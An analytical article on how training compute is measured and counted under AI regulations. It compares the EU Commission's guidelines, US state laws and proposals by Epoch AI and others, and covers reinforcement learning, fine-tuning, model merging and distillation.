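The Frontier Model Forum's hardware method leaves out utilisation and multiplies total chip-days by the chip's peak speed. For Llama 3.1 405B that gives 1.1 × 10^26, almost three times the design-based figure and just above the 10^26 threshold in California's and New York's laws. The Forum suggests using the method for first assessments, to narrow down which models need a closer look. This works because a model whose total is below the threshold when its chips are assumed to run at peak speed cannot have exceeded it. But the Forum also calls both the hardware method and the design-based formula valid, though it regards the formula as more precise. If a law accepted either, the choice of method would determine whether Llama 3.1 405B was covered.

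Researchers also disagree about which method to prefer. Epoch AI counts operations from the model's design when it has the details, because this avoids guessing utilisation. Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique and does not require developers to disclose the model's design. But it cannot separate different kinds of work running on the same chips. If the law excludes particular techniques from the total, developers can subtract them only with the design-based method, so the legal definition partly determines how developers have to measure.

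### Numerical precision

Chips such as the H100 run twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so a developer that switches to 8-bit training can reach a compute threshold in about half the time on the same hardware.

The Frontier Model Forum, Erben and colleagues, the Commission and Epoch AI all count every operation as one, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues justify this by noting that models trained with the same number of operations differ only marginally in capability between 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The Forum explicitly includes integer operations, as the 2023 US order did. The Commission mentions only floating-point precision, in keeping with the AI Act, which measures its threshold in floating-point operations. That wording could leave a gap if developers moved most of their training to integer arithmetic.

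Precision still matters to the hardware method, even if operations count equally at every precision, because the peak speed has to match the format that the developer used. Epoch AI describes a small medical model trained for a week on a single chip. Its developers reported neither the precision nor whether they used the chip's faster circuits, and those two omissions alone could change the estimate by a factor of four. Large runs often mix formats. When a chip does both 16-bit training and 8-bit text generation, Erben and colleagues recommend the cautious choice of using the 8-bit peak for everything, which overstates the total.

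Erben and colleagues themselves depart from equal counting when they discuss models with single-bit parameters, where additions replace most of the multiplications. They suggest that the factor of six in the design formula might drop to as little as 0.16 for these models. But they got that number by dividing six by 38.3, the factor by which the simpler operations reduce energy use, not the number of operations. Removing the multiplications and keeping the additions would only cut the count by about half. With a factor of 0.16, a training run that the standard formula puts at 10^26 FLOP would count as 2.7 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold. Nobody appears to train frontier models with single-bit parameters at present, but a treaty would need to rule out in advance converting energy savings into a lower operation count.

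### Recomputation to save memory

The forward pass produces intermediate results, called activations, that the backward pass needs. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass adds two operations per parameter per token, which raises the count from six to eight, an increase of a third.

The Frontier Model Forum does not count recomputation because it saves memory without improving the model, and the Commission does not require developers to include it. Casper and colleagues object that this exclusion is one of several that would let developers leave substantial parts of their work uncounted. Their general rule is to count every operation the hardware performs, even multiplications by zero.

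If the total is supposed to indicate capability, the Forum has the better argument. A developer with more memory could train the same model without the extra operations, so a rule that counted them would treat two identical models differently. The rule from Casper and colleagues has a practical advantage, though, because a monitoring device that counts operations on a chip would also count repeated ones. Whether utilisation figures include recomputation depends on the definition used. NVIDIA's definition includes only the operations that the design requires, so it excludes recomputation, whereas one based on the chip's own activity would include it. The Commission asks for "GPU utilisation" in its annex without specifying which definition applies.

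For most of Llama's pre-training, Meta didn't have to decide whether to count recomputed operations, because it arranged the work so that it could train on texts of 8,000 tokens without recomputation. If it had recomputed everything, a count of every operation performed would have been about 5.1 × 10^25. For a model at 8 × 10^24 operations without recomputation, full recomputation would raise the total above 10^25.

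### Sparse models and long contexts

Many recent models use a design called mixture-of-experts, which divides the parameters into groups and sends each token through only a few of them. For these models, the formula uses the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token. Trinity Large uses 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* gives its training compute as 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Putting all 400 billion parameters into the formula would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 31 times as much.

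Erben et al. and Epoch AI both specify active parameters. Counting the operations the hardware carries out gives the same answer, because the chips do no calculations with the groups of parameters that a token skips. The European Commission's simplified formula uses the total number of parameters, but the Commission offers it only for some dense models. For other models, developers have to work out the operations in each full pass.

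Sparsity can also exist on a much finer scale. Some NVIDIA chips can skip half of the calculations if a developer sets half of the parameters in each small block to zero. Erben and colleagues would count only operations that involve non-zero parameters. This method agrees with Casper and colleagues' if the chip skips the zeros, but not if it multiplies by them anyway.

Long texts add work that does not depend on the number of parameters. To interpret a token, a language model compares it with the tokens before it, a step called attention, so each token costs more as the text gets longer. In a standard design, the extra work is a fraction of the usual six operations per parameter, roughly equal to:

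text length ÷ (12 × width)

A model's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. For that model, attention adds about 4% to the operation count when sequences are 8,192 tokens long, and about 67% when they are 131,072 tokens long.

According to Erben and colleagues, only about 5% of Llama's training involved such long texts, so the overall effect was small. Their more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 operations, compared with 3.8 × 10^25 from the simple formula. They recommend the simple formula in most cases and a more detailed one when training is mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. Anyone using a detailed formula must also decide whether to count comparisons with later tokens, which the model ignores. NVIDIA's operation count for Llama at 8,192 tokens probably includes them, which would explain why it is 9% above the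 simple formula rather than 4%.

The Commission's annex gives a test for when this extra work is negligible, but the test seems to contain an error. It accepts the simple formula for a dense model whose parameter count is well above a twelfth of the context length in tokens. For a text of 131,072 tokens, a twelfth is about 11,000, and every modern language model has many thousands of times more parameters than that. The Commission probably meant the model's width. Llama's width is far above a twelfth of the context length at 8,192 tokens but not far above it at 131,072, where attention adds a good deal of work.

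The four sets of rules compare as follows on these points. "Not specified" means that the document has no explicit rule.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Design formula, or chip-days at peak speed | Reasonable estimates with an itemised report | Both methods, geometric mean | Any method that is accurate enough |
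| Precision | All operations equal | Not specified | All operations equal, with a suggested exception for one-bit models | All operations equal |
| Recomputation | Excluded | Counted | Not specified | Need not be counted |
| Sparse models | Not specified | Operations that the hardware carries out | Active, non-zero parameters | Operations in each full pass |
| Tolerance | 5% for approximations | Left to regulators | No detailed tracking below 20% | 30% overall |

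### How much error the rules allow

The percentages in the last row refer to different things. The Frontier Model Forum accepts simplifications that together change the total by less than 5%, a limit that doesn't apply to the overall error. Llama's attention correction is nearly 7%, so the simple formula doesn't quite meet the Forum's standard for that model.

Erben and colleagues got their 20% figure by rounding up the spread between the two methods after averaging. They reason that a developer need not track work in detail if that work adds up to less than the measurement uncertainty. But leaving work out always lowers the count, whereas measurement errors can raise or lower it. A developer that left the untracked work out of its total could count 10^25 FLOP for a model that used 1.25 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues let the regulator require developers to count a particular technique, but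 the regulator would first have to know about it.

The European Commission gives developers the most latitude. They may use any method as long as, in their own best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission explains that developers may have to estimate before training is complete, and expects them to document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

Near the 10^25 FLOP threshold, this tolerance can leave it unclear whether a model is above or below the line. A developer that reports 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP meets the accuracy standard if the true total is anywhere between 6.9 × 10^24 and 1.29 × 10^25. A model that used 1.2 × 10^25 could therefore have an acceptable estimate below the threshold, and one that used 8 × 10^24 could have one above it. Only a report that meets the standard and is below about 7.7 × 10^24 or above about 1.43 × 10^25 shows which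 side of the threshold the true total is on. The annex does not specify which end of the range developers should compare with the threshold.

The 30% tolerance is probably acceptable under the AI Act. At the recent growth rate of training compute, 30% corresponds to only about two months of growth, and the Commission can still designate a model that falls just short of the threshold. The tolerance is also small compared with the error in outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it expects the true figure to lie within a factor of three.

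A ban at the same threshold would be harder to administer. Pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took just under 10^25 FLOP by the simple formula, but a correction for attention as large as Llama's would put it over. Two governments could therefore apply the Commission's rules in good faith and disagree about whether the run was legal.

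## Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and models built in several stages

The usual formula, six operations per parameter per token, suits a model trained on a fixed body of text. In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own training text, much of which may never be used to update it. Developers also train other firms' models further, merge several models into one, and keep updating models after release. More precise measurement helps with these practices only after someone has decided which operations count toward the finished model.

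### What reinforcement learning spends

A round of reinforcement learning begins with rollouts. A model needs one forward pass for every token it writes, at about two operations per active parameter. If it has N active parameters and writes G tokens, generation takes about:

2 × N × G

The next step is scoring the rollouts. A program that checks a final answer adds almost nothing to the count, while a reward model with M parameters processes every rollout and adds about 2 × M × G operations. Some methods also run a frozen earlier copy of the model over the same text to keep the new version from drifting too far from it, which adds another two operations per parameter per token.

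The developer then trains the model on the rollouts it has decided to keep. If they contain K tokens, the forward and backward passes take about:

6 × N × K

How compute divides between generating rollouts and updating the model depends on how many rollouts the developer discards. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes a million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, and a program scores them. Generation takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP. If the developer trains once on every rollout, the updates take 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or three-quarters of the total. If it keeps only one rollout in ten, the updates take 6 × 10^20 FLOP, and generation accounts for 77% of the total. Generation and updates take equal compute when the developer keeps a third of the rollouts.

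Morrison and colleagues found that rollouts took 87% of the energy in Olmo 3 Think's post-training, but their share of the operations was probably lower. A model writes one token at a time, and the chips are idle for much of that time while parameters arrive from memory. During updates, the chips can process whole texts at once. If they reached 40% utilisation during updates but only 10% during generation, a developer that used the hardware method of counting and assumed 40% throughout would report four times the rollouts' actual compute.

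Erben and colleagues use AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, to show how much compute can be left out when only a model's updates are counted. For each move, AlphaGo Zero's neural network suggested where to play, and a search procedure then ran the network many times to explore how the game might continue. The search produced a better choice than the network's first suggestion, and the network trained on the result. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so the updates were about 0.2% of the total.

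Erben and colleagues would count all of it, because their rule includes work that produces training material tailored to the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's games reflected how it played at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different model.

Language models rarely come close to AlphaGo Zero's ratio, because an ordinary rollout uses no search and only one forward pass per token. To match it, a developer would have to keep only about one token in 1,600. But the ratio would rise quickly if developers added a search to each step of a model's reasoning.

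The rule is harder to apply to preference tuning. Erben and colleagues apply it to Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute made by post-training Llama 3.1 405B. The developers collected answers from a pool of other models and from the model itself, had a capable model such as GPT-4o grade them, and paired good answers with bad ones. Erben and colleagues treat all these answers as reusable data and leave out the compute used to generate them, even when the model being trained generated them. They count only the updates and the passes that calculate how likely the model was to give each answer. That comes to about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original training.

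In reinforcement learning, however, they would count the compute used to generate the model's own answers. The difference seems to be whether the developer generates the answers during training or beforehand. A developer could therefore lower its compute total by generating many answers in advance, although a model usually learns less from answers by an older version of itself.

The European Commission's annex tells developers to count the forward passes used to generate any synthetic data that is not public, including samples they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts all 100. The annex does not mention rollouts by name, but a rollout is text that a model generates for its own training, so the natural reading is that every rollout counts, whether or not the developer keeps it.

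The annex exempts the compute used to train a reward model but does not mention the compute used to run one. Running the reward model probably counts, because the Commission's general rule covers everything that contributes to a model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues reach the same result for a reward model that stays fixed. When two models learn from each other during training, Erben and colleagues would count the training of both, but the Commission's exemption makes no exception for that case.

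### How large post-training has become

Fine-tuning used to add little to a model's training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of pre-training. They had to guess the batch size, and assumed 9,000 steps, each with 16,000 examples of 1,000 tokens. The estimate excludes preference tuning. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) similarly reports that most language models once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training.

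That changed around September 2024, when developers found ways to make much larger amounts of reinforcement learning worthwhile. Erben and colleagues' 20% figure for DeepSeek-R1 is a share of all its training compute, while Epoch AI's one-fifth for R1-Zero is a fraction of pre-training compute, or about 17% of the combined total. Anyone comparing such percentages has to check which total each one uses and whether it includes rollouts.

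Epoch AI infers that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though OpenAI has not published either total. According to Epoch, OpenAI got better results by post-training a smaller model than by making pre-training larger. The same amount of post-training on a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and high-quality data than OpenAI had time for, with competitors such as Anthropic ahead in coding. The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

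Epoch illustrates the saving with rough costs. If GPT-4.5 needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, the new techniques could give the same overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The total cost would fall about ninefold, and post-training's share of it would rise from 1% to 9%. If compute fell in the same proportion, a developer could match a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP using about 5.4 × 10^24, well below the EU's threshold. Epoch warns that the estimate of a tenfold saving in pre-training is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

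Epoch expected the fall in total compute to be temporary. At the growth rate it cites, tenfold every four months, post-training compute would rise from one-fifth of pre-training compute, as in R1-Zero, to equal it in about three months if pre-training stayed the same. Post-training would then take up so much of the compute budget that its growth would have to slow. Epoch therefore predicted that OpenAI's next flagship model, which it called GPT-6, would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

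Few developers publish enough to show whether post-training has caught up with pre-training. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, among the makers of reasoning models they had observed, only DeepSeek had shared details of its training methods or compute use. The Allen Institute's figures for Olmo 3 allow a rough comparison for a smaller developer. Pre-training took about 977,000 chip-hours. The four parallel fine-tuning runs and the 21-day extension of reinforcement learning together took about 150,000, or 15% as much. This leaves out the reinforcement learning before the extension, so the full percentage was higher. Post-training may have taken a smaller share of operations than of chip-hours, though, because rollouts use chips inefficiently.

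### Fine-tuning in US and EU law

Executive Order 14110 did not mention fine-tuning, which hardly mattered when fine-tuning added 1% to total training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how a developer could have used this gap. The developer would train a model to just below 10^26 operations, then continue training it on general data and call the second stage fine-tuning. The finished model could be as capable as one trained from scratch above the threshold, but the developer might not have had to report it.

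The AI Act avoids this by referring to the "cumulative" amount of computation. Recital 111 includes activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment" and lists fine-tuning as an example. It does not list reinforcement learning, but the examples are not exhaustive and reinforcement learning clearly has that purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos think it is still uncertain whether "cumulative" covers every small amount of fine-tuning.

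California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a fine-tuned model only if the starting model was already covered and the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. On Pistillo and Villalobos's reading, fine-tuning would not have counted at all if the starting model was below 10^26 operations. SB 53, which California later enacted, includes subsequent fine-tuning in a model's total compute.

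Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it uses more than 15% of the original training compute, whether in one stage or several. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1%, and regulators could hardly track it all. The website Hugging Face alone hosted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama models at the end of 2024.

The 15% comes from *Chinchilla*, a 2022 study of how prediction error falls as compute rises. Error in that data had a standard deviation of about 1%, so Pistillo and Villalobos require a 2% improvement before they are confident that extra training has made a difference. By the study's scaling law, that takes 14.4% more compute:

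0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This is a reasonable way to find the smallest useful amount of extra pre-training, but a poor guide to reinforcement learning, which can improve a model much more per operation. Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training used less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, so the proposal would leave out one of the best-known capability gains of recent years. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge in a footnote that one fine-tuning method greatly improved performance with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

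The rules give different answers for a model that its developer trains with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tunes with another 2 × 10^25:

| Rule | Treatment of later fine-tuning | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Not specified | Unclear |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Relevant only if the starting model is already covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Included | Covered |
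| AI Act | Included | Above 10^25 before fine-tuning |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | Included above 15% of the original compute | Covered, at 22% |

### When one firm modifies another's model

Many firms start from a model that another developer has released, and the AI Act does not specify when such a firm takes on the duties of a provider. Under an indicative rule in the European Commission's guidelines, a firm becomes the provider of the modified model if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

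The Commission expects a change on that scale to alter the model significantly. For models with systemic risk, it also thinks the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how the risk would change. It chose a fraction over a fixed number because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed number would have treated firms differently depending on the size of the model they started from.

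If a firm doesn't know the original model's total training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) if the original model has systemic risk, and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP (a third of 10^23) for other general-purpose models.

Suppose a firm modifies Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A third of that is about 1.27 × 10^25. If the firm fine-tunes the model on 2 trillion tokens, it uses:

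6 × 405 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^12 ≈ 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 13% of the original compute, so the firm does not become a provider. If Meta had kept its figures secret and the firm had no way to estimate them, the limit would have been 3.3 × 10^24, and the same modification would have made the firm the provider of a model with systemic risk.

Now suppose the firm uses reinforcement learning instead. The model writes 10 trillion tokens of rollouts, a program scores them, and the firm trains on 2 trillion of those tokens. The updates cost the same as before, but the rollouts add:

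2 × 405 × 10^9 × 10 × 10^12 ≈ 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is about 1.3 × 10^25, or 34% of the original, so the firm becomes a provider only if rollouts count. Rollouts probably do count here, because the guidelines use the broader, cumulative definition of training compute for models with systemic risk. For smaller models, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, and it is unclear whether that includes generating the rollouts.

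Both versions of this example are very large projects, and the Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach the limit. A firm that does reach it by modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on all the duties for such models. If the model is an ordinary general-purpose one, the firm's documentation and copyright duties cover only the modification.

The fallback is stricter than the ordinary rule for every model whose true total is above 10^25. An original developer can therefore impose duties on firms that build on its work by withholding its total, though it gains nothing obvious from this.

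The guidelines also do not specify whether separate modifications are counted together, so a firm might keep each one below a third and still retrain most of the model. Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal would prevent this by counting all fine-tuning together.

The other gap concerns models just under the threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training comes to about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the simple formula. If that were its total, another firm could take it past 10^25 by adding 10^24. The firm would not become a provider, because it would have added only about a tenth of the original compute, and the original developer would not have done the extra training. Neither would clearly have to notify the Commission, though the Commission could still designate the model on its own initiative. Erben and colleagues would require notification in such cases once the combined compute of the original and later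 training is reasonably certain to exceed the threshold.

### Merged and reused weights

Developers can also combine models that already exist. One common method is to average the parameters, or weights, of several versions of a model. Another is to use several trained models as the experts in a mixture-of-experts design. Combining models takes little computation, so the new model's compute total depends almost entirely on how much of the earlier training is counted.

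Erben and colleagues consider a developer that joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They would count only the compute of the largest model, giving 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission includes the training compute behind all the combined weights, which gives 10^26 FLOP. The AI Act's presumption applies only above 10^25 FLOP, so the combined model would not meet it under the first approach but would have ten times the threshold amount under the second.

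Erben and colleagues reason that joining models mostly uses capabilities they already have, so adding up their compute would exaggerate what the result can do. They compare it to an ensemble, in which the models stay separate and a program sends each question to the most suitable one, and they would not add up compute there either. They admit that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. Because they had seen no evidence of this, they recommend the simpler rule until regulators find that someone is exploiting it.

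Their rule for averaged weights is different. If the models all started as copies of one model, they count that model's training once and then add the later training of every copy. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, makes ten copies, and trains each on a different subject with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If it averages the copies, the total is 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If it combines them as experts in a larger model and counts only the largest expert, the total is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The training is the same in both cases, but only the averaged model exceeds the EU's threshold.

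The Commission's approach avoids this inconsistency, and it is harder to exploit because splitting the training among several models does not reduce the total. But it is more likely to overstate capability. Erben and colleagues point out that merged models do not improve in proportion to their combined compute, and that some developers routinely merge parallel training runs. Adding up every run could discourage merging, which is a useful technique. The annex also lacks an explicit rule that a common starting point counts only once. Counting it ten times in the example above would give 9.5 × 10^25, but the Commission presumably did not intend the same operations to be counted repeatedly.

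A developer can also reuse a single model by adding parameters to it and continuing to train, which is called model expansion. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to produce the original weights counts toward the expanded model's total. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators also take into account the compute that expansion saves, which they estimate at 20% to 76% of what it would take to train an equally capable model from scratch. If that meant adding the saved compute to the total, a model that used 3 × 10^24 operations could count as anything from 3.8 × 10^24 to 1.25 × 10^25. The adjusted figure would be closer to what regulators care about, but it would no longer be a count of operations, and a developer could easily dispute which end of the range applied.

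### Models that developers keep updating

All these rules assume that training ends at some point, so that a developer can report a total. Some developers may be moving towards continuous training, in which they keep updating a model without a clear final run.

The European Commission defines a model broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes any later development by the same provider, even after release. An update therefore does not create a new model or reset the compute count. A provider whose model starts below 10^25 FLOP has to monitor its compute throughout the lifecycle.

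This fits awkwardly with recital 111, which refers to work done "prior to deployment". A provider could argue that training after release does not count because the model is already in use. The Commission could reply that each update takes place before the updated version is deployed. Its guidelines clearly support that reading, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

The broad definition also creates a problem when a provider makes several versions of one model. Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, then uses another 8 × 10^23 to train a version for programming and the same amount to train one for conversation. Each version took 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP including pre-training, but the shared pre-training and both versions together took 1.06 × 10^25. Training one version does not make the other more capable, which is a good reason to count them separately,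 but the guidelines treat everything after pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle.

A running total can also stop reflecting what the model can do. If a provider retrains a model every month to update its knowledge of recent events, the total keeps rising whether or not the model gets better at anything else. An old model could therefore cross the threshold while a more capable new one stayed below it.

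Continuous training also makes it harder to say when a provider has to notify the Commission. With a single planned run, the provider can estimate the total before training starts. Erben and colleagues suggest that under continuous training, the duty should begin when a provider commits to a programme that it expects to exceed the threshold within a defined period. For example, a model that starts at 8 × 10^24 FLOP and gains 6 × 10^23 a month passes 10^25 in the fourth month. The provider would have to notify the Commission at the outset if the period were six months, but could wait a month if it were three. Erben and colleagues do not propose a length for the period.

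## Synthetic data and distillation

A model can have a low training compute total because much of the compute it benefits from went into another model. When a model generates rollouts for its own reinforcement learning, all the operations belong to one project. But a developer that trains on a different model's output also benefits from the operations used to train that parent model, which may have finished training a year earlier or belong to another company.

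### How a parent's abilities reach another model

In the simpler route, the parent writes worked solutions, explanations or computer code, and the new model trains on them as it would on text by people. The parent may have needed a great deal of training before it could write a correct solution, but for the new model the solution is one more example to imitate. The developer needs only the parent's answers, so it can use a model that it can access only through a paid service.

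The other route uses the parent's output probabilities. Before a language model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. After the words "The meeting is on", a parent might give 30% to "Monday", 25% to "Tuesday" and almost nothing to "purple". Ordinary training shows the new model only the token that came next in the text. If the new model gave that token a probability of q, its error is:

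−log q

In distillation from probabilities, the new model tries to match the parent's whole list. If the parent gives token i a probability of p_i and the new model gives it q_i, the error is:

−Σ p_i log q_i

The sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The new model learns from one sentence that several days were plausible and roughly how plausible each was, which is much more than it learns from seeing "Monday". But the developer must be able to read the probabilities, and a paid service may return only text. Epoch AI uses "distillation" only for this method and calls the first one "synthetic data", but legal definitions can cover both.

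Synthetic data and distillation both involve three uses of compute: training the parent model, running it to produce text or probabilities, and training the new model. Using human-written text involves only the last. Running the parent model can itself take substantial compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating the synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about 25% as much compute as its pre-training, though it calls phi-4 a fairly extreme case. That figure excludes the training of GPT-4o, the stronger OpenAI model that Microsoft used to generate the data. Epoch AI's published compute totals for models exclude synthetic data generation.

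### What the European Commission counts

For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission counts the forward passes that generate non-public synthetic data, including those for samples the developer discards. In its example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps ten counts all 100. The narrower definition behind the 10^23 figure probably excludes synthetic data.

The Commission exempts the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public text. It also exempts the compute used to train parent models, as it does for reward models. The parent model exemption applies even when a model learns from its own outputs, but the compute used to update that model's parameters still counts.

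The exemption for public data makes sense when a developer has collected text from the web without knowing who or what wrote it. But the annex does not limit the exemption to data from other people. A developer could generate a dataset, publish it, train on it, and argue that the generating compute no longer counts. The exemption's wording would cover this case, although the Commission's reason for it would not apply, because the developer would know exactly which text was synthetic. The drawback for the developer is that competitors could use the published data too.

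The parent exemption does not cover the small models that some developers make by deleting parts of a large model and then using distillation to repair the damage. These models start from the parent's weights, and the annex counts the compute behind any weights that a developer reuses. If a similar model started from random weights and learned from the same parent, the parent's training compute would not count toward its total. The two models could perform equally well and have totals that differ by a factor of 50.

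Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, reads the guidelines differently. It advises that the original model's compute counts towards smaller variants, whether the developer made them by distillation or by quantisation (storing the same weights less precisely). This is plausible for quantisation, which keeps the original model's weights, but it is hard to reconcile with the annex's exemption for distillation.

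The European Commission's position may also have changed during drafting. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, published in April 2025, included activities "directly feeding into" training and gave synthetic data as an example, but did not mention the parent models used in distillation. Casper and colleagues read the draft as including the training of parent models and supported that. The final annex, published in July, expressly excluded that training.

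Neither version deals clearly with models that improve training data without writing it. Epoch AI notes that developers use models to filter existing text by quality, and that the makers of Kimi K2 used models to generate practice environments, including tools, tasks and scoring rubrics. The Commission's general rule, which covers all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, seems to include this work. Its specific rule on synthetic data may not, since a model that filters text generates no training data.

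### Why the JRC's experts would leave reusable data out

Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, which they compare to preparing a dataset. A developer can store the text and use it years later or to train an entirely different model, so the compute does not belong to any one model. They add that an auditor would find it difficult to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. However, they acknowledge that recital 111 suggests this compute should count.

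The preference tuning of Tülu 405B shows how they draw the line. The answers, ratings and pairs could all help to train other models, so the compute behind them does not count. The probabilities that Tülu itself gave to the paired answers are useful only for training Tülu, so they do count. The pairs contained about 150 million tokens, and recording the probabilities adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six:

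8 × 405 × 10^9 × 150 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

This figure includes no compute from the models that wrote and graded the answers, although the preference tuning depended on them. Adding their compute would be difficult. Tülu's developers based their method on UltraFeedback, which used 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed training compute.

Erben and colleagues think the problem would remain even if every developer had published full records, because nobody can say how much of a parent's training went into the quality of the answers it wrote. Even if an experiment showed how much one parent had raised Tülu's scores, there would be no reliable way to convert that gain into a number of operations. The whole stage raised Tülu's average score only from 58.2 to 61.2, so adding the full training compute of several frontier models would have greatly exaggerated what Tülu got from them.

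Their treatment of output probabilities is less convincing. When a parent model supplies probabilities during training, they would count its forward passes (though not its training) because the output is specific to the model being trained. That is true if the new model writes the text and the parent assesses it. If the text is fixed, the parent gives the same probabilities whichever model is learning from them, so a developer could store and reuse them like any other dataset. They accept that distillation needs separate consideration but do not settle how to treat this case.

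### One small model under different rules

Suppose a company has a parent model with 200 billion active parameters, which it trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The parent writes 10 trillion tokens of text. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes:

2 × 200 × 10^9 × 10 × 10^12 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

The company then trains a dense model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, half of them from the parent and half from other sources:

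6 × 30 × 10^9 × 20 × 10^12 = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Under the Commission's rules, the smaller model's total is 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Generating text with the parent model accounts for more than half of that total, because the parent has nearly seven times as many parameters.

This assumes that the company keeps everything the parent generates. If it discards three-eighths of the output and still wants 10 trillion tokens, the parent has to generate 16 trillion, and the total reaches 10^25 FLOP. If the company kept only one sample in ten, as in the Commission's own case, generation alone would take 4 × 10^25 FLOP, putting the model far above the threshold.

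The total changes again if the parent supplies probabilities instead of writing text. Supplying them for all 20 trillion tokens takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP, because the parent has to process every token. The table shows the results when the company discards nothing.

| Rule and method | Counted besides the smaller model's own training | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission, private text | Writing the text | 7.6 × 10^24 |
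| European Commission, public text | Nothing | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Erben and colleagues, text | Nothing | 3.6 × 10^24 |
| Erben and colleagues, probabilities | The parent's forward passes | 1.16 × 10^25 |
| Casper and colleagues, private parent | Writing the text and training the parent | 2.08 × 10^26 |

The highest total is 58 times the lowest. Measurement error is small by comparison, since the Commission allows an error of 30% and the two standard estimation methods usually differ by less than a factor of two.

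### Data from another company's model

The example was easy to calculate because one company owned both models. A firm that buys answers through another company's service knows how many tokens it received, but usually not how many active parameters the model has. Without that number it cannot use the formula. Erben and colleagues point out that the hardware method does not help either, because the chips are in someone else's data centre.

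A firm that buys a finished dataset knows even less. It may not know which model generated the text or how much the seller discarded. A seller might keep the best of ten answers to each question, or the best of 100, so two datasets that look alike could differ tenfold in the compute used to generate them.

In its consultation paper, the European Commission recognised both problems and proposed accepting reasonable estimates if the developer documented its method. The final annex has no separate provision for bought data, and a buyer probably could not honestly claim that its estimate is accurate to within 30% if the parent model's size is secret.

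Casper and colleagues suggest estimating the compute from what the buyer paid and the market price of computing. This can be badly wrong, because the price of the service also covers idle chips, staff and profit. Suppose the parent in the example belonged to another company, which charged $1 per million tokens, or $10 million for the 10 trillion tokens. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million for 10^25 operations, the buyer would estimate 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the true figure and enough to push the model over the EU's threshold.

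The amount a firm pays for model output is easy to audit, even when the compute used to generate it is uncertain. This is one reason Casper and colleagues want a separate threshold for cost, under which a firm that bought $10 million of model output would have to report that amount.

### The distillation clause in New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislators tried to cover distillation without adding together the compute of the original and distilled models. The bill's text, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, defines a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, or a model that a developer produces by applying "knowledge distillation" to a frontier model.

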